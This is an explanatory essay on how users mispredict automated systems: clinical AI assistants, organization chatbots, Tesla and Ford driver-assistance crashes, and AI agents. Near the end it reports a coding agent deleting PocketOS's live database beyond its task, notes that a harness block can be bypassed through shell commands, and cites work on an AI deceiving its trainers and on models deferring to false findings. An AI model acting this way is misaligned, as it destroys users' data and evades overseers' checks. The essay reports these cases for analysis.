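None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation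 also weakened a duty that already applied to all providers and deployers, who now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy instead of ensuring that it is sufficient.

### When the probabilities are unknown

A deployer can often rank two gaps without knowing every number. In the company with the tidying agent, the deletions rank second with backups in place, as long as q is below 6 percent. The staff can test whether it is by deleting sample files and trying to restore them. They don't need to know whether q is 1 percent or 3 percent.

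The probability of a rare failure is harder to estimate. If the agent has completed 300 trial runs without deleting a needed file, the true rate could plausibly be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Without backups, the yearly loss would then be $900,000 or $900, so the wrong expectation could belong near the top or the bottom of the list.

Using the 3/n bound as the value of p doesn't solve this. The estimated loss would be $900,000 after 300 clean runs and $90,000 after 3,000, so the ranking would partly measure how much each gap had been tested. It would also compare a pessimistic figure for deletions with a best estimate for summaries. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods like this makes comparisons incoherent, and that multiplying several upper bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*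 recommends using all available information about the probability, including how similar systems have behaved, and accounting for the full range of uncertainty in the decision. There may be little such information for a new kind of agent.

Replacing the numbers with words can hide the problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives a worked example of an AI system that deceives its trainers about its goals. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the risk is extremely critical. That may be right, but almost any imaginable disaster that nobody could detect would get the same rating, so the method can't rank these disasters against each other.

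Failures that nobody has listed get no score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can broadly identify in advance how a system will fail, an assumption that fits language models poorly in open-ended settings. Sampling can bound the chance of an unseen failure, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of it can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

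The deployer can still limit the damage. If the company removes the agent's permission to delete files permanently and has it move them to a folder where they are kept for 90 days, a wrong deletion will usually take a few minutes to undo instead of costing $50,000. This works whether the agent makes the mistake once in 100 requests or once in 100,000, and it also protects against some mistakes that nobody thought to list.

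## When users expect correct advice from a chatbot or clinical assistant

People who ask a chatbot or clinical assistant what to do usually expect a correct answer. Many also assume that the system will ask for any information it needs and tell them if they are wrong. A company can't take back bad advice once someone has followed it, whereas it can restore a file that an agent deleted by mistake if it has backups.

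### How an assistant can both help and mislead doctors

Doctors can become more accurate with an AI assistant and still follow much of its bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called CORA on 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then gives a language model's answer along with the passages it cites. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer.

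Accuracy across the 736 responses rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The last two rows of this table were calculated by subtracting from the published totals.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
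| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

When the physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they took its advice 64.3 percent of the time (relative AI reliance). When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time (relative self-reliance) and gave up a right answer in the rest. Their accuracy still rose, mainly because the first situation occurred 171 times and the second only 48.

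The physicians were also somewhat selective about which advice they followed. Their rate of switching to correct advice was 29 percentage points higher than their rate of giving up correct answers. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, this difference was 1.5 points when the AI gave no explanations.

Yet CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. That would have corrected 61 more wrong answers but made 25 more right answers wrong. Their caution was worthwhile only if the errors it prevented were, on average, at least 2.4 times as harmful as the errors it left in place. This may be so, because missing a melanoma is far more serious than missing a case of rosacea, but both count equally in a test score.

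A clinic shouldn't conclude from this study that its doctors should accept all of CORA's advice. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough relevant material, fewer than half of the original set, and CORA would probably do worse on the rest. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so reconsidering may explain part of the gain. It probably explains little, because the physicians corrected none of the 44 answers on which they and CORA were both wrong.

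### What citations did to reliance

Before giving their final answers, the physicians judged whether each cited passage supported what CORA had said. These judgments were closely related to whether they followed CORA's advice.

| What the physician did | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Took CORA's advice when it was right and they had been wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
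| Kept their answer when they had been right and CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more likely to accept CORA's answer when they saw support for it, whether the answer was right or wrong. The gap between how often they switched to right advice and how often they gave up a right answer was 12 percentage points with support and 26 without it.

Giving weight to the passages was reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the questions for which most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8 percent of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

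Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation. Their data can't establish this, because they did not vary the passages, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think the passage supported it. The figures for wrong advice are also based on only 48 decisions.

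### When the user has no medical training

A doctor can compare an assistant's answer with her own knowledge, but most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms can't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read invented medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

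When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 percent of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

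Some of the trouble began with users giving the models too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out details needed to identify the condition. Users supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Someone who expects a chatbot to do the same may get a confident answer based on only some of the relevant facts.

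Even more was lost after the models made a good suggestion. They mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. The share was only slightly higher in users' final lists, at 39 percent, so users were not very good at picking out the right suggestions.

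The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were only imagining that they were ill, and the scoring favored long lists, since one relevant condition was enough and wrong ones were not penalized. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. But when a model already names a relevant condition 95 percent of the time, more medical knowledge can improve results on this task only slightly. Larger gains would require better questions to the user and answers that make the most likely explanation harder to overlook. Newer models may provide these, but a deployer would have to test them with real users to find out. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o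 play the patients, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers often plant errors in an AI's advice to see how clinicians respond. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies, though the size of the drop is far less certain.

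*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. The 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that made that many errors.

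Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free suggestions scored 84.9 percent. But the trial had no group without AI, and some of the difference is due to the first group getting less correct help, not to the errors misleading them.

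Clinicians may also accept advice they don't much trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject 21 AI recommendations each. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They accepted about two thirds of all recommendations, although the AI was right less than half the time and they learned the result after every case. This was a pilot study, and diagnosis may not have been part of the nurses' work.

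A clinician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6 percent of the time with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 percent of consultations. But doctors who couldn't see it did so in 38.8 percent, because the cases were hard. The assistant's influence is therefore closer to the 17-point difference, which could be due to chance. The company that makes the assistant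 employed some of the paper's authors.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which readers diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the reader gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the reader had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 readings went from right to wrong in agreement with it. Across all assisted readings, 32 went from right to wrong for any reason, while 477 went from wrong to right.

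Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, also counted only cases where wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then two weeks later with AI. Such reversals occurred in about 7 percent of assessments. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but did not make reversals more frequent.

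The way an assistant presents its advice may also affect how often users repeat its mistakes. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 63 to 80 percent of cases when that diagnosis came first in a list of five, and in 25 to 31 percent when it was the only one offered. Each figure comes from only a few of the study's 20 patient cases, and GPT-4 made different mistakes in the two formats.

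A deployer can't identify misled users just by asking who felt influenced by the AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Ratings of the AI's influence were higher in both groups than among students whose accuracy stayed the same.

### Chatbots that organizations offer

An airline's service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant gives information on the organization's behalf, so users may reasonably assume that someone has checked it. But these systems can hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible statements that the organization's policies or records don't support. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies to learn whether users notice. They found few studies that tested such advisers in real use, so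 it isn't known how often an airline's customers believe a false answer from its chatbot. Most of their evidence comes from related tasks such as quizzes, web searches and simulated advice.

The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. It classifies all 18 studies as examining whether people relied on the AI, but only 6 as examining checking and 2 as examining doubt. The studies therefore rarely show whether someone who acted on a false answer never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. An organization would need to know which, because a link to the source helps only people who already want to check.

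Satisfaction scores won't reveal the problem either. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people using AI search to choose a car reported a more satisfying experience than people using ordinary search, even when the AI search users' decisions were less accurate.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though another page of the website had the correct information. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Other lawyers have kept repeating the mistake of those who cited six invented cases. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations.

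### Whether the system will correct the user

People who mention their own opinion when asking for advice may be relying on the system to object if they are wrong. Language models often agree instead. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable.

Expert users can have the same problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) tested four models from one company on questions about medical images. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers gave it a false finding. When the text attributed the finding to a radiologist, the models gave up their correct answers in 77 to 89 percent of cases. When a software tool returned the same finding, the rate ranged from 8 percent for the strongest model to 83 percent for another. The models almost never mentioned the conflict in their explanations.

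This was a pilot with 20 cases, so the percentages are rough. The models also received the two kinds of finding in different ways, so the word "radiologist" may not explain the difference. Still, a doctor who gives an assistant her reading of a scan before asking for a second opinion may just get that reading back. She would learn more by asking for the assistant's reading before giving hers.

### Whether safeguards hold in long conversations

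Users and their families may also expect a chatbot to respond safely to someone in crisis. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

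This makes the safeguards hard for outsiders to test. A parent might type a few alarming questions into a new chat and get a hotline number each time. That shows how ChatGPT responds at the start of a conversation, but even 300 such tests would be poor evidence of how it responds after weeks of messages.

OpenAI has since made changes that it says include sending sensitive conversations to safer models, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, had improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others. These percentages don't show how many unsafe responses remain. A 39 percent improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 50 to about 70 percent, or from 70 to about 97 percent.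 The company still describes recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the safeguards can weaken, but it doesn't show that weakened safeguards caused any particular death. Several families allege that ChatGPT contributed to a death. CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, say a chatbot guided him to the decision. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive.

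A complaint gives one side's account, and a court would have to examine the whole conversation and other possible causes. The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, shared counsel and used long identical passages in their complaints.

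The clinical experiments, by contrast, measured errors carefully, but they used test questions, stored images and simulated patients, so they don't show how many real patients wrong advice has injured.

### When wrong advice is dangerous

When a user believes wrong advice and acts on it, the harm is serious only if nobody catches the error in time and the damage is large or permanent. Money can make up for most of what a misinformed airline passenger loses, and when a lawyer files an invented citation, the opposing side and the judge can both look it up.

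In medicine, the chance of catching an error depends partly on what the advice leads to. If an assistant wrongly suggests cancer, the patient will usually have a biopsy, which can reveal the mistake, but there may be no follow-up if it wrongly suggests that a mole is harmless. The user whom a model told to lie down in a dark room might also have had no follow-up, for a condition that can kill within hours. False reassurance may also be easy to accept, since participants in every group of Bean and colleagues' study tended to underestimate how urgent their symptoms were.

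Someone in distress who has been talking to a chatbot for weeks may be in even more danger. The user may be in no state to judge the answers, and nobody else may be reading them. If the chatbot's safeguards weaken, there could be no other check to prevent a death.

When a clinic offers its patients a chatbot, the conversations most worth reviewing are those in which the chatbot told a patient to stay at home. A nurse who reads them the same day may still catch a mistake, while a patient sent to a doctor will be examined anyway.

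## When drivers expect the car to cope

Most cars that can steer themselves depend on the driver to catch their mistakes, sometimes within seconds, as when the car is steering toward a parked fire truck. A driver who expects the car to cope may not be watching, and may not know that it has stopped steering.

### Losing track of the mode

Airline pilots had this problem before drivers did. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots understood the flight management system, a cockpit computer that can fly much of a route in any of several modes. Their paper "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?" is about losing track of which mode an automated system is in.

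A mode error is an action that would be right in one of a machine's modes but is wrong in its current mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* attributes such errors to a combination of a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. In 1992 an Airbus A320 descending toward Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 people. The crew had probably entered "33" for a 3.3-degree descent, but the autopilot was in a mode where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper.

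The mistaken belief behind such an error is called mode confusion. Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* lists poor feedback from the machine and inadequate mental models among the main causes. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* argues that problems also arise when people don't understand how the current mode behaves. A driver can know that the car is steering itself, for example, and still be wrong about whether it will stop at a red light.

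### What the driver still has to do

Partial automation, or Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, controls a car's steering and speed. The driver does everything else, including watching for hazards and noticing when the system fails. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also responds to traffic signals and changes lanes, but is still Level 2.

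Drivers can take back control by braking or turning the wheel, or the system can sound an alert for them to take over. The hardest case is a hazard that the system hasn't detected, because no alert sounds and the driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing down.

Drivers can be slow to take over even when the car alerts them. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated car that sometimes asked them to resume driving when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At 70 miles per hour, a car would travel about half a mile before the slowest driver took over. People react faster in an emergency, but only after they recognize it.

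### What investigators found in Autopilot crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, investigated Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. The other 467, including 13 fatal crashes that killed 14 people, fell into three groups. The last column of this table is an interpretation, because crash data doesn't record what drivers believed.

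| What happened | Crashes | What the driver may have wrongly expected |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | The car would brake or steer away |
| The driver's steering turned off Autosteer and the car left the road | 111 | The car was still steering |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | The system could handle the conditions |

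For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports a time of five seconds or more in 59 of these crashes and under two seconds in only 8. In the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

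At 70 miles per hour, a hazard five seconds away is about 510 feet ahead. Hard braking on a dry road takes about 230 feet, so the driver has time to stop but must start braking in less than three seconds. Someone who is watching the road but waits three seconds for the car to brake by itself will hit the hazard if the car does not.

The 111 crashes in the second group look like mode confusion. Turning the wheel hard enough canceled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering. Of the 55 crashes investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's input. NHTSA also tested other makers' systems, which paused their steering when the driver turned the wheel and then resumed it. The agency thinks drivers may have turned Autosteer off without knowing it, though some may have known and lost control.

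NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The evidence that drivers were inattentive is strong, but it is less clear what they believed. A driver who trusted the car to stop would probably brake late, but so would one who was looking at a phone and not thinking about the car at all. The files also leave out everyone who noticed a mistake in time, so we can't tell from them how often drivers fail to do so.

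Ford has had the same problem as Tesla. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two 2024 crashes in which Ford cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at over 70 miles per hour, killing three people. In both cases a vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the obstacle. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The board found that one driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen and relied too much on the automation. The other was impaired and speeding, and had probably been using her phone, so over-reliance was only part of the explanation.

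### Names and weeks of use

NHTSA also criticized the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, tested what people infer from such names in a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard the names of two of five Level 2 systems, without the makers' names, and said what would be safe to do while using them. For Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the others. Six percent thought it would be safe to take a nap, twice the share for the other names.

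Most of these people had never used the systems, so the survey measured first guesses. Owners learn more by driving, but what they learn can make them less careful. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 people, half of whom got a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. Once they were used to it, they were more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. These ratios are rough because only ten people drove the Volvo, and a driver with both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road.

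A driver who has never seen the system fail has only a little reason to relax. By the 3/n rule, a system that has gone 40 commutes without failing could still have a failure rate of about 7 percent per commute. Software updates may also make the driver's experience out of date. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that each FSD update improved some behaviors and worsened others.

### The recall and the cases still open

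In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, to update their software. In its filing, which NHTSA published, Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. One danger it listed was that drivers might not recognize when the feature was off. The remedy, as quoted by Teslarati, included eventually suspending drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

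By January 2026 almost 99 percent of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Whether the update worked is much less clear. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation after 20 crashes in updated cars. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes alone don't show that the update failed, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

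Two investigations of FSD deal more directly with prediction. One covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that the system either gave no alert or gave one immediately before the crash. Tesla judged that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In July 2026 the agency requested more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which said that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene. Drivers who can see through light glare have little reason to suspect that it is impairing the cameras.

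The other investigation concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most commonly, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Some appeared to stop completely at a red light and then drive on, which is particularly hard to anticipate because the stop suggests that the car detected the light. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where a local driver might have learned to take over but a visitor would have had no warning. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

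*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 reported crashes for July 2026 involving Tesla's driver assistance, four of them fatal, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further cases in November. A report that the system was on doesn't establish that it caused the crash. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, the driver told police that self-driving was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). He may have been confused about the mode or trying to avoid blame.

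In 2025 a court ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a Florida crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. Tesla has appealed and has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that the company had marketed Autopilot deceptively. Tesla now calls its more advanced system Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

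### Tesla's reply

Tesla says it tells drivers what they must do. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), the company says both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. This is accurate, and drivers who had followed the instruction could have avoided many of the crashes NHTSA reviewed or made them less severe.

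But many of the drivers who crashed had met the requirements that Tesla's system used before the recall to check that drivers were engaged. They could reasonably have taken the lack of an alarm to mean that they were paying enough attention. Tesla's leaders have also encouraged drivers to expect the car to cope. Reuters (2026) quotes chief executive Elon Musk telling shareholders in November 2025 that the company almost felt comfortable letting people text and drive. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, though videos can't show how common this is.

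Tesla's second argument is that cars using its systems crash far less than others. For much of 2025 its executives said that FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Reuters found that the company had compared only those Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed with all crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed. Counting only airbag crashes in both groups reduced the advantage from about ten times to about three.

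Even that figure makes the software look safer than it is. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars of every make have more safety equipment. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and can turn it off when traffic gets difficult. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on within the last five seconds, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver took over just before a crash and the car still crashed six seconds later, Tesla would count it as a crash under human driving.

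The company now claims that FSD is seven times safer. If the airbag error inflates this figure by the same factor of three, FSD is only a little over twice as safe, and the other corrections could eliminate that remaining advantage.

The crash counts don't prove that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving either. NHTSA doesn't require carmakers to report how many miles their cars drive, as Senator Markey's office (2026) complains, so a record month may partly reflect more driving. Even an accurate average crash rate would describe the driver and the software together, and drivers couldn't learn from it when they need to intervene.

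### Protecting drivers who predict badly

Car makers can prevent some of this harm without changing what drivers believe, most simply by limiting where drivers can turn the system on. Tesla designed Autosteer, when used without its city-street feature, for highways that vehicles can enter only by ramps. In July 2023 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway in Virginia, and someone died. If Autopilot had been unavailable on roads with cross traffic, the driver wouldn't have needed to know that it might fail to detect a truck. Such limits also keep drivers from using the system on some roads where it would have worked.

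Lower speeds also help whether or not the driver is paying attention. The Ford in the second BlueCruise crash was doing 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone, so it had about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at the limit. The NTSB found that at 45, the car's collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact. The board criticized Ford for not requiring speed assistance during partial automation and for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking.

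Driver monitoring is meant to ensure that someone catches the system's mistakes, and how well it works depends heavily on what the car counts as attention. Ford's camera reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced briefly at the road, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. It also couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. Drivers may also adapt to monitoring. In 2024 the Insurance Institute reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They learned to predict when its reminders would escalate and to respond before then, which doesn't require predicting what will happen on the road.

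Limits on speed and location will probably reduce harm, because they work even if the driver does nothing. The case for monitoring is weaker until someone compares crash rates with and without it, which neither the recall documents nor the Ford investigation does.

### Who has to predict a driverless car

Passengers in a driverless car don't have to supervise it, but police, road crews and other drivers still have to predict what it will do. They didn't choose the system and may never have been told how it behaves.

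On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. As Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

An officer who parks a patrol car across a lane expects drivers to stop, and workers behind it may rely on that and stand in the road. They can't test the software first, and no screen shows them whether an approaching car has detected the closure. The senators' letter cites a report of a similar problem, in which five Waymos blocked first responders during a shooting. CBT News reports that NHTSA is also examining Waymo's fix for violations around school buses, because most of the incidents happened after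 the company had completed it.

Waymo's overall record is much better than these cases suggest. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers in the same cities, after adjusting for the type of road. Reuters describes Waymo's methods as more rigorous than Tesla's. But an injury rate doesn't include a blocked ambulance or a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone, so it can't show whether road crews can predict what the cars will do.

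California's ban protects freeway crews without requiring them to learn anything about the software. A week later, Waymo's cars were still driving on city streets, where police and road crews also close lanes.

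## When users expect an agent to stay within the task

Someone who asks an AI agent to fix a typo on a website expects it to edit one page. The agent may also be able to empty the customer database, because a small request doesn't limit what the agent has access to.

### How an agent turns a request into actions

An agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts its plan, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs to ask something. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The agent reads photos of the receipts, sorts the expenses and enters them in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent might ask whether it should look up the expense policy on the company's shared drive. An agent with access to the drive could also open it without asking.

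Anthropic describes four parts of an agent. A language model chooses each step. Tools, such as email or expense software, let it act. The harness is the program around the model, which holds its instructions and guardrails. The environment determines which files and systems the agent can reach. The model acts by issuing a tool call, a structured request that the harness carries out, blocks or passes to the user for approval.

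The harness can control some calls better than others. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that coding agents have built-in tools for common jobs such as reading files, and the harness can check each use of them. But these agents can also run shell commands, which can start almost any program with the user's privileges. If the harness stops the built-in tool from reading a file, the agent may still be able to print that file with a shell command. A user who sees the first attempt fail could easily conclude that the file is safe.

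Users also don't mention most of what they don't want an agent to do, since a human colleague wouldn't need to be told. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about their agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the project's introductory page. Neither agent exceeded its permissions. The users had based their predictions on the task they had in mind, which was much narrower than the access they had granted.

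### How PocketOS lost its database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool. PocketOS's founder describes the incident in Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its account in Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts differ on some of Railway's safeguards but not on the main steps.

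The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. A developer would have expected it to report the problem and wait.

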